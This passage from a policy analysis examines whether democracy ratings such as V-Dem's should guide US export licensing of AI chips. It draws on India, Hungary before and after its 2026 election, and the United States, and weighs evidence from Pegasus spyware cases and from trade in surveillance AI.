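*India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 agreed to install an AI supercomputer in India using chips from the American company Cerebras. When the article appeared in June 2026, G42 still needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips in Abu Dhabi, but apparently not in India. G42 could therefore get chips more easily by putting them in another country, though it would still be the same company with the same royal chairman.

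Besides Pax Silica, India belongs to the Quad, through which it works with the United States, Japan and Australia on security and technology. It is not a US treaty ally and still describes itself as non-aligned. Rhodium Group doubts that a country can host American compute, use American models and stay neutral. It thinks that in return for closer alignment, India will want things like stable tariffs and reliable access to the best models.

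### Whether it mattered that officials called India a democracy

American officials often call India a democracy. In March 2021, the same month V-Dem downgraded India, the Quad's leaders said they wanted a region "anchored by democratic values". When the United States and India launched an initiative on critical technologies in January 2023, they said that "shared democratic values" should shape how people design and use technology.

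Two years later the same administration gave India the same default chip cap as Saudi Arabia. Outlook Business reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule as a way to ensure that "our allies" could get advanced technology. The cap is the clearest available test of whether the democratic language affected chip policy, and it evidently did not. BIS also did not cite India's democracy as a reason for the 2018 promotion, and by 2026 Helberg was speaking of trusted partners.

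India's reputation may still have helped indirectly. Members of Congress seem to have objected much less to its chip imports than to those of the Gulf monarchies, perhaps because they are more comfortable with a country that holds real elections. But they had other reasons to worry about the UAE, including Emirati payments to a company partly owned by the US president's family.

### If policy followed V-Dem

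If BIS required a licence for AI chips going to any country that V-Dem classes as an autocracy, and Pax Silica admitted only democracies, India would face the licence requirement and be excluded from Pax Silica, even allowing for V-Dem's margin of error.

India's losses would depend on what BIS did with the applications. If it usually approved them, as the 2023 rule envisaged for Saudi Arabia, Indian buyers would face delays and American cloud companies might build elsewhere. If it usually refused them, as it long did for China, India would lose chip imports that Gupta values at about $2 billion a year. The TechInsights analyst expects that Indian developers would then have to use older hardware, train their models abroad or settle for narrower systems. Gupta thinks the country needs 6 to 9 gigawatts of data centres within five to seven years. At Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt,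 that means:

6 × 500,000 = 3 million to 9 × 500,000 = 4.5 million chips

Gupta sells this kind of capacity, so his estimate may be high, but India could not get even a tenth of that amount from older stock.

The American-led coalition would also lose a great deal if it turned India away. Rhodium Group argues that no single member can match China in both production capacity and market size, and that India may be the largest available source of both. India's IT companies could also sell American AI to businesses in countries where American firms have little reach. If Washington excluded India, Indian developers would have more reason to use Chinese models, which Rhodium Group says already appeal to them.

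The strict policy would not even be safer on leaks, because it would exempt Brazil and Malaysia.

V-Dem's own investigators call the cut-offs between its four classes arbitrary, and the thought experiment of excluding India discredits using those classes as a rule for deciding who gets compute. It does not make the index worthless, because excluding a country can do harm even if its rating is accurate. V-Dem has never recommended using its classes to license chips.

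Others will accuse Washington of a double standard, saying it overlooks in a useful partner what it would condemn in a rival. The charge is unfair to BIS, which has never claimed to license chips by regime type. It is reasonable against politicians and companies that cite democratic values to justify their choice of partners, if they count India as a democracy without considering what has happened to its press. Repression in India is a concern, partly because researchers have found spyware on Indian journalists' phones.

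Anyone who wants to include India should therefore say which fact justifies it. If the reason is that voters took away the government's majority in 2024, that should also count for any other country whose rulers can lose elections, however V-Dem classifies it. An argument based on India's size and its rivalry with China is much like the one for the UAE, and would be just as strong if India stopped holding elections.

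## Hungary and the United States: countries whose classification changes

A government that hosts a data centre must keep its promises for as long as the site operates, which can be decades. A regime label must stay accurate for that long to help predict whether the government will keep them. V-Dem has lowered its classification of both Hungary and the United States since 2010, and in April 2026 Hungarian voters removed the government responsible for their country's democratic decline.

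### How Hungary became the standard example

Nord and colleagues classify Hungary as a liberal democracy in 2010, when Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took office, and as an electoral autocracy from 2018. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest drop among countries now declining from a previously stable level.

Orbán did most of this through legislation. Fidesz won about 53% of the vote in 2010 but just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Within two years it had written a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and redrawn the electoral districts. In 2014 and 2018 it kept its two-thirds majority with less than half of the party-list vote. The owners of more than 400 pro-government news outlets gave them to one foundation in 2018. Opposition parties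 could still campaign and independent journalists could still publish, so Hungary fits Levitsky and Way's definition of competitive authoritarianism unusually well.

Hungary's democratic decline attracted more attention than Serbia's similar decline because Hungary belongs to the EU, which requires its members to be democracies. In 2022 the European Parliament called Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". The EU also withheld money from Hungary, and the new Hungarian government is trying to recover €16.4 billion of it.

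### Chips, shared supercomputers and Chinese suppliers

Hungary's reclassification did not change its standing in American export rules. Hungary was one of the first 36 countries eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization when BIS created that exception in 2011, and it remained eligible after V-Dem stopped counting it as a democracy. The AI Diffusion Rule did put Hungary in the middle tier, but BIS put 16 other EU members there too, all of them democracies.

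Hungarians can also use chips that never enter Hungary. A company in Budapest can rent servers in Frankfurt through the EU's single market. Hungary belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's programme of shared supercomputers, so its researchers can apply for time on JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Diffusion Rule would have stopped German companies from renting Hungarian companies enough compute to train a frontier model, but it would have allowed smaller rentals. To keep compute from Orbán's government, American officials would have needed the help of every other EU member.

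The EU took a narrower approach. From December 2022 it barred new EU funding for Hungarian universities run by public-interest foundations, because politicians close to Orbán sat on many of their boards. The measure depended on who controlled particular institutions, so the EU could apply it without first agreeing on how to classify the country.

Orbán's ties to Chinese technology companies gave Washington a more practical reason for concern. Huawei runs a large supply centre in Hungary, and Orbán refused to exclude the company from the country's 5G networks. The Chinese battery maker CATL chose the city of Debrecen for a plant costing over €7 billion. Such ties are only loosely related to regime type, since German mobile operators also bought a lot of Huawei equipment. They also outlast the government that encouraged them, because a new prime minister inherits the equipment and the jobs.

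### The April 2026 election and the new parliament

The final count gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz fell to 36.7% and 52 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the pro-democracy network D-Hub. Turnout was 79%. Fidesz had designed the electoral system to favour the largest party, and this time the system favoured its opponents:

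Tisza: 141 / 199 ≈ 71% of the seats for 55% of the vote

Fidesz: 52 / 199 ≈ 26% of the seats for 37% of the vote

The new parliament has used its majority quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. According to Bayer's *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (2026), the limit applies retroactively, so Orbán has already exceeded it. On July 13 parliament passed a package that allows the president to be removed for refusing to sign a constitutional amendment, limits members of parliament to 12 years, and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting it and calling the measure anti-democratic (New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026)). By the end of November the government had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's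 *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

Orbán also changed the constitution without the opposition's votes and used retirement ages to remove judges, so the resemblance is uncomfortable. Magyar's defenders can reply that Orbán's appointees would otherwise block every reform. President Tamás Sulyok, for example, was widely seen as an Orbán loyalist (ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026)).

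Other measures look more clearly democratic. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) lists a new agency to recover stolen public assets, a decision to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, and the closure of the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civil society groups. He concludes that the news is good overall, despite some stumbles. His conclusion is notable because he warned in 2002 against assuming that countries in transition are heading for democracy.

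Electoral reform is probably the best test of Tisza's intentions. In July the party said it was preparing a more proportional system that would make it harder for any single party to win a constitutional majority (HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026)). A party that wanted to entrench itself would be unlikely to give up rules that had just given it 71% of the seats for 55% of the vote, but at that stage the reform was only a plan.

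### When the ratings will catch up

None of the three main indices has reclassified Hungary since the opposition won, because their current editions describe 2025 and the next ones are due in early 2027. An official who relied on V-Dem in December 2026 would therefore still treat Hungary as an electoral autocracy, nearly eight months after the election. V-Dem took longer to record Hungary's earlier decline. It first reported in 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy, a change it now dates to 2018.

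To count as a democracy again, Hungary would have to raise its Electoral Democracy Index from 0.42 to above 0.5 and also pass V-Dem's two election tests. Other countries have made larger gains soon after a change of government. On the closely related Liberal Democracy Index, Mauritius gained 0.286 between 2023 and 2025, and Poland gained 0.228 between 2022 and 2025.

Keeping the improvement is harder. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) cites a study of 102 attempted recoveries since 1900, nearly 70% of which ended in democracy. But a follow-up study found that 90% of democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the past thirty years went through another autocratic episode within five years. Such an episode need not end democracy, but it did in Zambia, which V-Dem classed as a democracy again in 2022 and as an autocracy in 2025. Scheppele thinks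 Magyar faces deeper damage than his counterparts in Poland or Brazil did.

An official who upgraded Hungary in 2027 should therefore be prepared to reconsider within a few years.

### Why V-Dem downgraded the United States

V-Dem has also reclassified the United States, which issues the licences, as an electoral democracy after more than 50 years as a liberal one. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of similar size took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under India's Narendra Modi.

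| Component | Earlier score (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The largest fall concerns Congress, which V-Dem's experts thought had become unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. It probably also explains the change of class. V-Dem requires a liberal democracy to score above 0.8 on an index that combines three of these components, legislative constraints, judicial constraints and civil rights. A simple average for 2025 gives:

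(0.61 + 0.84 + 0.82) / 3 ≈ 0.76

If legislative constraints had stayed at 0.86, the result would have been:

(0.86 + 0.84 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.84

The United States would then have passed this test, although V-Dem also sets separate ones for law enforcement and access to justice.

V-Dem's experts assess the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 rating of the United States still relied on the 2024 vote, which they considered free and fair. This limited how far the rating could fall. The rating also contained no information about whether Donald Trump's second administration would hold fair elections.

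Four of V-Dem's principal investigators criticise the annual report for inflated language but agree that the American decline is "the big story" of the year. However, experts may react more strongly to a country that dominates the news than to a similar decline elsewhere. Other raters are less severe. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, and the EIU has called it a flawed democracy since 2016.

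### Whether the United States is competitive authoritarian

Levitsky and Way go further than any of these indices. In early 2025 they argued that constitutional democracy in the United States was breaking down and giving way to competitive authoritarianism. According to Fair Observer's summary, they reasoned that Trump was overcoming the legal barriers with surprising ease and that the courts were a surmountable obstacle. That May, in an article with Daniel Ziblatt, they wrote that the change had already happened. By December all three wrote that the country "has descended into competitive authoritarianism", in an essay quoted by the newsletter Democracy Americana (2026).

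Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026) makes the case in more detail. It argues that elections remained real, but that the administration used federal law enforcement and other parts of the state against the press, law firms, universities and individual critics. Gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) and corporate money obtained under pressure made the contest even less fair. Using eleven criteria from their earlier study of 35 regimes, they find the United States comparable to Orbán's Hungary and much milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. They do not expect the regime to last, because American companies, civil society and private wealth are too strong. Levitsky called the slide "quite reversible" in an interview with Rupar and Benson, *Steve Levitsky on the slide into “competitive authoritarianism”* (2026).

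Other scholars have more confidence in American institutions. In his 2024 book *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat*, the political scientist Kurt Weyland argued that populist leaders rarely destroy democracy unless institutions are weak and the leader gets an unusual opportunity, such as a severe crisis. He considered American institutions strong. Weyland wrote before Trump's second term, so events since then could have proved him wrong.

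V-Dem's rating also conflicts with Levitsky and Way's conclusion. V-Dem scores the United States at 0.74, far above the 0.5 it requires of a democracy, and scores Hungary below 0.5. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh the evidence. For Levitsky and Way, a country is not a democracy if its government systematically uses state agencies against opponents. In V-Dem's scheme, such abuse mostly lowers the liberal components, and a country can score poorly on those and still be an electoral democracy.

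Levitsky and Way's description of the abuses seems largely consistent with V-Dem's evidence. The comparison with Hungary is less convincing for 2025, because by then Orbán had spent 15 years reshaping the courts, the media and the electoral system. In the United States, the states still ran elections, and many state governments opposed the president.

### What the midterms showed

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Landers, 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*). According to Hindustan Times' *How Democrats broke into Republican America* (2026), they took nine Senate seats from the Republicans, the most since 1958, and at least 46 House seats. They also won 12 of the 15 districts that states had redrawn between censuses to favour Republicans.

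American voters could therefore still defeat the governing party. That rules out a façade regime, but the system could still be competitive authoritarian. Opposition parties do win unfair elections, as Levitsky and Way pointed out before the vote and as Tisza had done in April. The redrawn districts are evidence for both sides, because they were an attempt to tilt the election that mostly failed.

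The result may improve the American rating, but not immediately. V-Dem's next report will include the 2026 election, but the new Congress takes office only in January 2027. If the new Congress starts to investigate the executive, the score for legislative constraints should rise in the 2027 data, which V-Dem will publish in 2028.

The change will affect foreign buyers sooner. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, who have attacked the chip deals with the UAE, will be able to set the committee's agenda and issue subpoenas. G42's licence-free access expires in April 2027, about three months after they gain those powers. Trump still controls BIS and can veto legislation, so G42 may well keep its access, but a normal democratic election has increased its political risk in Washington.

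### Labels, licences and leases

Chips and data centres remain in a country after its classification changes. Some recent changes happened within the term of a single export licence, and many more could happen during a data-centre lease.

| Change or commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| G42's approval to receive AI chips without a licence | 270 days |
| US fall from liberal to electoral democracy | 1 year |
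| Mauritius' return from autocracy to democracy | 2 years |
| Zambia's return from democracy to autocracy | 3 years |
| Standard BIS export licence | 4 years |
| Hungary's fall from liberal democracy to electoral autocracy | 8 years |
| Typical lease on a large data centre | 10 to 15 years |

Suppose an American cloud company had signed a 15-year lease in Budapest in 2010. By V-Dem's current dating, Hungary was a liberal democracy when the lease began and an electoral autocracy for about its last seven years, so the label at signing would have been wrong for nearly half the lease. The lease would have ended in 2025, the year before Orbán lost. If the company had then signed a new one, the label could be wrong again within two years.

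These are selected cases, and most countries change slowly. The four V-Dem investigators point out that only 4 of 179 countries had a statistically significant change in their Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. If every country ran that risk each year, independently, the chance of at least one such change during a 15-year lease would be:

1 − (175/179)^15 ≈ 29%

This is only a rough guide, because a country's score can change significantly without changing its class, and the annual figures miss a slow decline like Hungary's. The risk that a label will change is also highest in the middle of the scale, where officials most need help. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, is unlikely to become a democracy soon, so its label will probably outlast any contract.

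BIS could limit the problem by granting shorter approvals, as it did for G42, and reviewing them when a government changes. A review would cover future deliveries and support, but it would not bring back chips the host already had. It would also make the site harder to finance, since lenders would have to accept that chip deliveries might stop long before the loan was repaid.

Even an accurate regime classification may not predict whether a government will keep its commitments. An ordinary transfer of power between two American parties was enough to make BIS abandon the Diffusion Rule within four months of issuing it, and would have been enough even if V-Dem's rating had not changed. The change in administration affected companies that had planned around validated status more than the change in regime class did.

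### Elections as the point of the label

Defenders of regime labels can reply that Hungary shows the labels work. On this view, democracies differ from dictatorships because voters can remove the government, and Hungarian voters did. A partner that can correct its own mistakes is safer over 20 years than one that cannot, even if its rating changes during that time.

This is a good argument for taking elections seriously, but not for dividing countries into democracies and autocracies. V-Dem's binary classification grouped Hungary with the UAE as an autocracy until Orbán lost. The category of competitive authoritarianism distinguishes the two because it requires that the opposition have a real chance of winning, so whether Orbán could lose was a more informative question for officials than whether Hungary was a democracy.

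Elections can also take a long time to remove a government that abuses its power. Orbán won four in a row and governed for 16 years, during which his government used Pegasus spyware on journalists. Sixteen years is about three generations of hardware for a data centre that replaces its chips every five years. The possibility of removal eventually gave Hungarians some protection, but it would have done little for anyone Orbán's officials had used those chips against in 2015.

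The reply also does not cover commitments that were kept, which a change of government can put at risk. According to D-Hub's briefing, Tisza is reviewing public contracts from the Fidesz years to recover misused money. A foreign cloud company that obtained its land or power supply through one of Orbán's allies might now have to defend the deal to a government that is probably more democratic than the one that agreed to it.

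## Whether regime type predicts surveillance and repression

Researchers found traces of Pegasus, spyware that its maker sells only to governments, on many people's phones, including those of Hungarian journalists under Orbán. Suspected users include Hungary, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Poland and Spain. At the time, V-Dem's ratings of these six countries ranged from closed autocracy to liberal democracy, so Pegasus allows a fairly good comparison of different regimes with the same tool. The comparison bears on two of the four questions, repression at home and accountability for misuse.

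### What Pegasus does and what forensics can prove

The Israeli company NSO Group makes the spyware Pegasus and needs the Israeli government's approval to export it, according to Direkt36's *Hungarian journalists and critics of Orbán were targeted with Pegasus*. Once on a phone, Pegasus can copy messages and photos and switch on the microphone and camera. Early versions needed the target to open a link, but later ones could get in through flaws in apps such as iMessage without the target doing anything.

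Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and Amnesty International's Security Lab do much of the forensic work. They search a phone's logs for the names of Pegasus processes and for connections to servers already linked to NSO. A match can show that Pegasus was on the phone, and often on which days, but rarely which government put it there. Investigators usually have to infer that from who was targeted and when.

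In April 2019, the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi asked several government departments for comment on a story about a Russian bank. Forensic analysis dated an attack on his phone to the next day, according to Other News' *Viktor Orbán using NSO spyware in assault on media, data suggests*. Direkt36, Panyi's employer, still called the evidence against the Hungarian state circumstantial. Stronger evidence came when a senior Fidesz politician let slip that the interior ministry had bought the spyware Pegasus, and the government then admitted using it but insisted that all the surveillance was legal (Direkt36).

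The evidence is also uneven across countries because it depends on victims getting their phones examined. A prisoner in Riyadh can't send a phone to Citizen Lab in Toronto the way a Catalan politician can. The known cases therefore probably understate how much closed autocracies use the spyware.

### Who the targets were

The first publicly known target of Pegasus was Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist. In August 2016 he received text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons, and forwarded them to Citizen Lab instead of opening the link. The link would have installed Pegasus through three iPhone flaws that Apple did not know about. Emirati police arrested him the next year. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison over social media posts, and another court added 15 years in 2024.

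Citizen Lab reported on October 1, 2018, that Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the attack to Saudi Arabia. Abdulaziz had been exchanging private messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul on October 2. NSO denies that its technology had anything to do with the murder, and nobody has shown that the messages prompted it.

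In Hungary, the targets of Pegasus included journalists, a publisher and an opposition mayor. Direkt36 reported in *Hungarian president's closest bodyguards targeted with Pegasus spyware* that they also included people inside the state, such as a counter-terrorism official and the president's bodyguards. In India, Amnesty found traces of Pegasus on the phones of two founders of the news site The Wire. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's numbers were on a leaked list of numbers that NSO's customers may have selected, but being on the list does not prove that an attack took place. The Indian government has neither confirmed nor denied buying Pegasus.

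The two democracies, Poland and Spain, had similar targets. Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish opposition senator, 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. In Spain, it found that spyware had targeted at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement, and confirmed infections on the devices of 51 of them.

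Regime type therefore did not determine whether a government put its opponents under surveillance, but it seems to have mattered much more for what happened to them next. Mansoor went to prison, while Brejza won a seat in the European Parliament in 2024. To repress the people it surveils, a government also needs police who will arrest them and courts that will convict them, and these are easier to find in the UAE than in Poland.

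### How common the tools are

Six well-known cases could be unrepresentative, so counts that cover most of the world are a useful check. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) describes an index that uses public sources to record which of four AI-powered tools a country has: facial recognition, city-wide sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media.

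Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democarcies but only 37% of closed autocracies in the first edition (2019) of his AI surveillance index. He classified countries by averaging their Freedom House, EIU and V-Dem scores, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*, a news report on the 2019 edition, quotes its conclusion that regime type is "a poor predictor" of adoption, which defence spending predicted better.

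The 2022 update found the tools in 97 countries, 52 of which V-Dem classed as democracies. A separate 2023 inventory by Feldstein and Brian Kot lists 44 autocracies and 30 democracies whose governments bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones. The percentages below are these counts divided by V-Dem's totals for roughly the same years.

| Technology | Autocracies | Democracies |
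|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance, 2022 index | 45 of 90 (50%) | 52 of 89 (58%) |
| Commercial spyware and phone forensics, 2011–2023 | 44 of 89 (49%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

Autocracies were about one and a half times as likely as democracies to have bought spyware or phone forensics, but slightly less likely to have AI surveillance. Guesses based on regime type alone would often be wrong about both kinds of technology.

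These counts show which countries have the tools but not whether they abuse them. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) states that it does not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate use, so a Danish airport gate and a Chinese police camera in Xinjiang could count the same. Journalists and public tenders also reveal more about surveillance in open countries, which probably makes democracies look like heavier users than they are.

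### The trade in facial recognition

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, analyses trade in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, including who buys it abroad. Its data build partly on Feldstein's. China exports much more surveillance AI than any other country. *Wired* reported that the first version of the study counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones.

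The 2025 version finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China. They are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home. In this trade, weak democracies therefore behave more like autocracies than like strong democracies, a difference that is lost when all democracies are put in one category.

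The result does not necessarily contradict Feldstein's, because the two measure different things. A rich democracy can buy facial recognition from a domestic company, which counts in Feldstein's index but not as an import. The first version of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* found the pattern particularly in countries that lacked their own AI investment or were experiencing unrest.

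The cause of this pattern is harder to establish. In the 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues found no such bias in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technology from China, so it is unlikely that autocracies simply trade more with China in general. Imports after unrest coincided with broader institutional decline, but the study does not show that the cameras caused it. A ruler frightened by protests may buy cameras and pack the courts for the same reason.

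The same four economists have better causal evidence from within China, in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local police bought more facial recognition after protests. Because people protest less in the rain, they then compared how many protests good weather produced in different places, and found fewer where the police had bought more of the technology. This suggests that facial recognition helps an autocracy suppress protest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) gives Beraja's explanation, that the systems deter people as a patrol would, without the expense of one. A study of China alone cannot show whether facial recognition would have the same effect under a government that could lose an election.

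### Hungary's facial-recognition law

Hungarian police had used facial recognition since 2015 for criminal investigations and missing persons, according to Michigan Public's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to ban LGBTQ+ public events* (2025). In March 2025 parliament banned assemblies such as Budapest Pride and let the authorities use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025). Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*.

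The government defended the law as child protection. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, argued that the law broke the act's Article 5, which restricts real-time facial recognition by police (heise online's *Pride parades*). Her objection is strong if police scan a crowd live, because the act's exceptions are for serious matters such as terrorism. It is weaker if police film a march and identify people afterwards, because Article 5 does not ban that.

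More than 100,000 people marched anyway in June 2025 (Washington Blade, 2025). Fining all of them the maximum would have raised:

100,000 × 200,000 = 20 billion forints, or about €50 million

The police announced in July that they would not penalise participants, though prosecutors later charged Budapest's mayor over the event. The law may still have frightened others into staying at home, as civil liberties lawyers had feared. The government also threatened to prosecute participants in a smaller march in Pécs that autumn, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

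The new government has undone part of this. Police approved the 2026 march, and in October parliament repealed the 2021 restrictions on LGBTQ content that Orbán had used to justify the ban (NRK's *Ungarn opphever anti-LHBTQ-lover* (2026)). Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that AFP called the vote the first significant step towards lifting the restrictions. But the broader power to identify petty offenders came from changes to separate laws on infractions and facial recognition, so repealing the content rules would not by itself remove that power.

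### Indian police and Emirati companies

Indian police forces adopted facial recognition without a specific law governing it. After the Delhi riots of 2020, the home minister told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people by comparing footage with driving-licence and voter-card photographs. Delhi's police later told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that they treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. A fixed threshold like this will produce many false matches if police search a large enough database.

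The southern state of Telangana was another early and heavy user, although a regional party opposed to the BJP governed it at the time. In 2021 police in its capital, Hyderabad, stopped the activist S.Q. Masood and photographed him without giving a reason. Masood asked the state's high court to rule the practice unconstitutional. Opposition-run states may therefore not protect Indians from surveillance, since they can refuse to help the national government and still build their own systems. India's 2023 data protection act also offers little protection, because it lets the national government exempt its agencies.

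In the UAE, the state buys surveillance technology and state-linked companies produce it. Dubai's police credited a network of facial-recognition cameras with 319 arrests in 2018, its first year. Some of those arrested were surely ordinary criminals, but no independent court or newspaper could check whether dissidents were on the watch list. Presight, a data analytics company, sells similar systems to cities and police forces. It is controlled by G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

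A different Emirati company, DarkMatter, employed former American intelligence officers to hack the phones of foreign officials and activists, again including Mansoor, as Reuters reported in 2019. By then the UAE could do for itself much of what it had bought from NSO, so an Israeli refusal to renew a Pegasus licence would have given Emirati dissidents only limited protection.

### Whether chips for large models add much

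Facial recognition requires very little compute. A common type of recognition network performs roughly 25 billion operations for each face. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, a single H100 could process:

197.9 trillion / 25 billion ≈ 7,900 faces a second

It would process the faces of all the marchers at Budapest Pride in about 13 seconds, not counting the time needed to find them in the footage and search a photo database. A shortage of chips cannot explain the police's decision not to fine anyone.

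Large language models could add something new, because they can read and summarise what people say, which used to need human listeners. Amodei's fear that a government could monitor every conversation depends on this. Psychologists have estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day, or some 21,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A modest model with 10 billion weights performs about 20 billion operations per token. For the UAE's 11 million or so residents, that comes to:

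11 million × 21,000 × 20 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10²¹ operations a day

At a tenth of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the job would take around 270 chips. Transcribing the speech would add to this, and a model ten times larger would need about 2,700. Both are far below the 35,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100, that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025. India has about 130 times as many people as the UAE, so even the smaller model would need around 36,000 chips there, nearly all of the GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission had secured by early 2026.

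These rough estimates suggest that limits on the chips needed to train large models would hardly constrain surveillance in a small, rich state, which could download a suitable model for free. The hard part would be collecting the conversations, which requires control of phone networks or microphones. In a large country, compute could be a real constraint for a few more years.

Cheap methods have long been enough for a government that wants to watch and repress a few hundred critics. Advanced chips matter mainly if it wants to watch everyone. The investigative outlet VSquare found that Hungarian services used locally developed spyware and tools for gathering information from public sources. According to American prosecutors, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees a decade ago to look up its critics' account details, and one of them received a watch worth at least $20,000. A jury convicted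 that employee in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

### Who answered for Pegasus

Countries differed more in how they dealt with misuse than in whom they targeted. The V-Dem classes in the table are for the years of the known attacks.

| Country | V-Dem class | Response within the country |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Closed autocracy | No known investigation |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | No known investigation |
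| India | Electoral autocracy | Supreme Court inquiry without the government's cooperation |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | No one held responsible under Orbán; wider review after the 2026 election |
| Poland | Electoral democracy | Parliamentary inquiries; criminal charges after the 2023 election |
| Spain | Liberal democracy | Government dismissed the intelligence chief within a month |

Victims of the Gulf monarchies got the most help from foreign courts. In 2021 the High Court in London found that agents of Dubai or the UAE had hacked the phones of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and of her lawyers, with his express or implied authority. The ruler denied it. In January 2026 the same court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay over £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a satirist living in London. American prosecutors fined three of DarkMatter's former hackers about $1.7 million in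 total. These judgments are valuable but do little for Mansoor, who is in an Emirati prison.

In 2021, India's Supreme Court appointed a technical committee to investigate the alleged use of Pegasus spyware. The committee found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The chief justice said the government had not cooperated, and the full report remained sealed. In 2025, the court said that a state could own spyware but that using it against the wrong people was a problem. The court was independent enough to start an inquiry, but it did not force the government to cooperate.

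Poland's opposition controlled the upper house of parliament when the Pegasus spyware scandal broke, and opened an inquiry there. After the governing party lost the 2023 election, the new justice minister disclosed that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people, including suspected criminals. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former deputy justice minister over the transfer of 25 million złoty from a fund for crime victims to pay for the spyware. The Constitutional Tribunal, full of the old government's appointees, ruled a new parliamentary inquiry unlawful.

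The Spanish government acted quickly, perhaps because it depended on Catalan votes in parliament. Its intelligence chief told a closed committee that a judge had approved surveillance of 18 people. That left most of the 51 infections unexplained, so losing one official was limited accountability.

### Hungary before and after the election

By November 2025, four years after the revelations, nobody in Hungary had been held accountable for the attacks on journalists. The Council of Europe's platform for the safety of journalists (2025) blamed "unjustified national security justifications". Orbán's claim that the surveillance was legal had some basis, because Hungarian law let the justice minister approve it without a judge. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2016 that this system violated the right to privacy, but the government left it in place.

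Magyar dismissed the heads of four security services in June 2026. On December 4 he said a review had found that the main domestic agency, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, spied on critics and the opposition without justification (Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*). The review identified 40 cases that could lead to legal action, according to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026). Parliament has received an interim report (B.T.'s *Magyar*, 2026), but it remains classified.

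Magyar is not a neutral source, since he was Orbán's opponent and says the services watched him too. His account has some support from before the election. In March, Telex's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* (2026) reported that the same agency had initiated a police case against people linked to Tisza. But Antipov (2026) points out in *Шпионы против своих. Мадьяр обвинил правительство Орбана в слежке и шантаже* that the government has not disclosed how many people it believes the services targeted or which tools they used.

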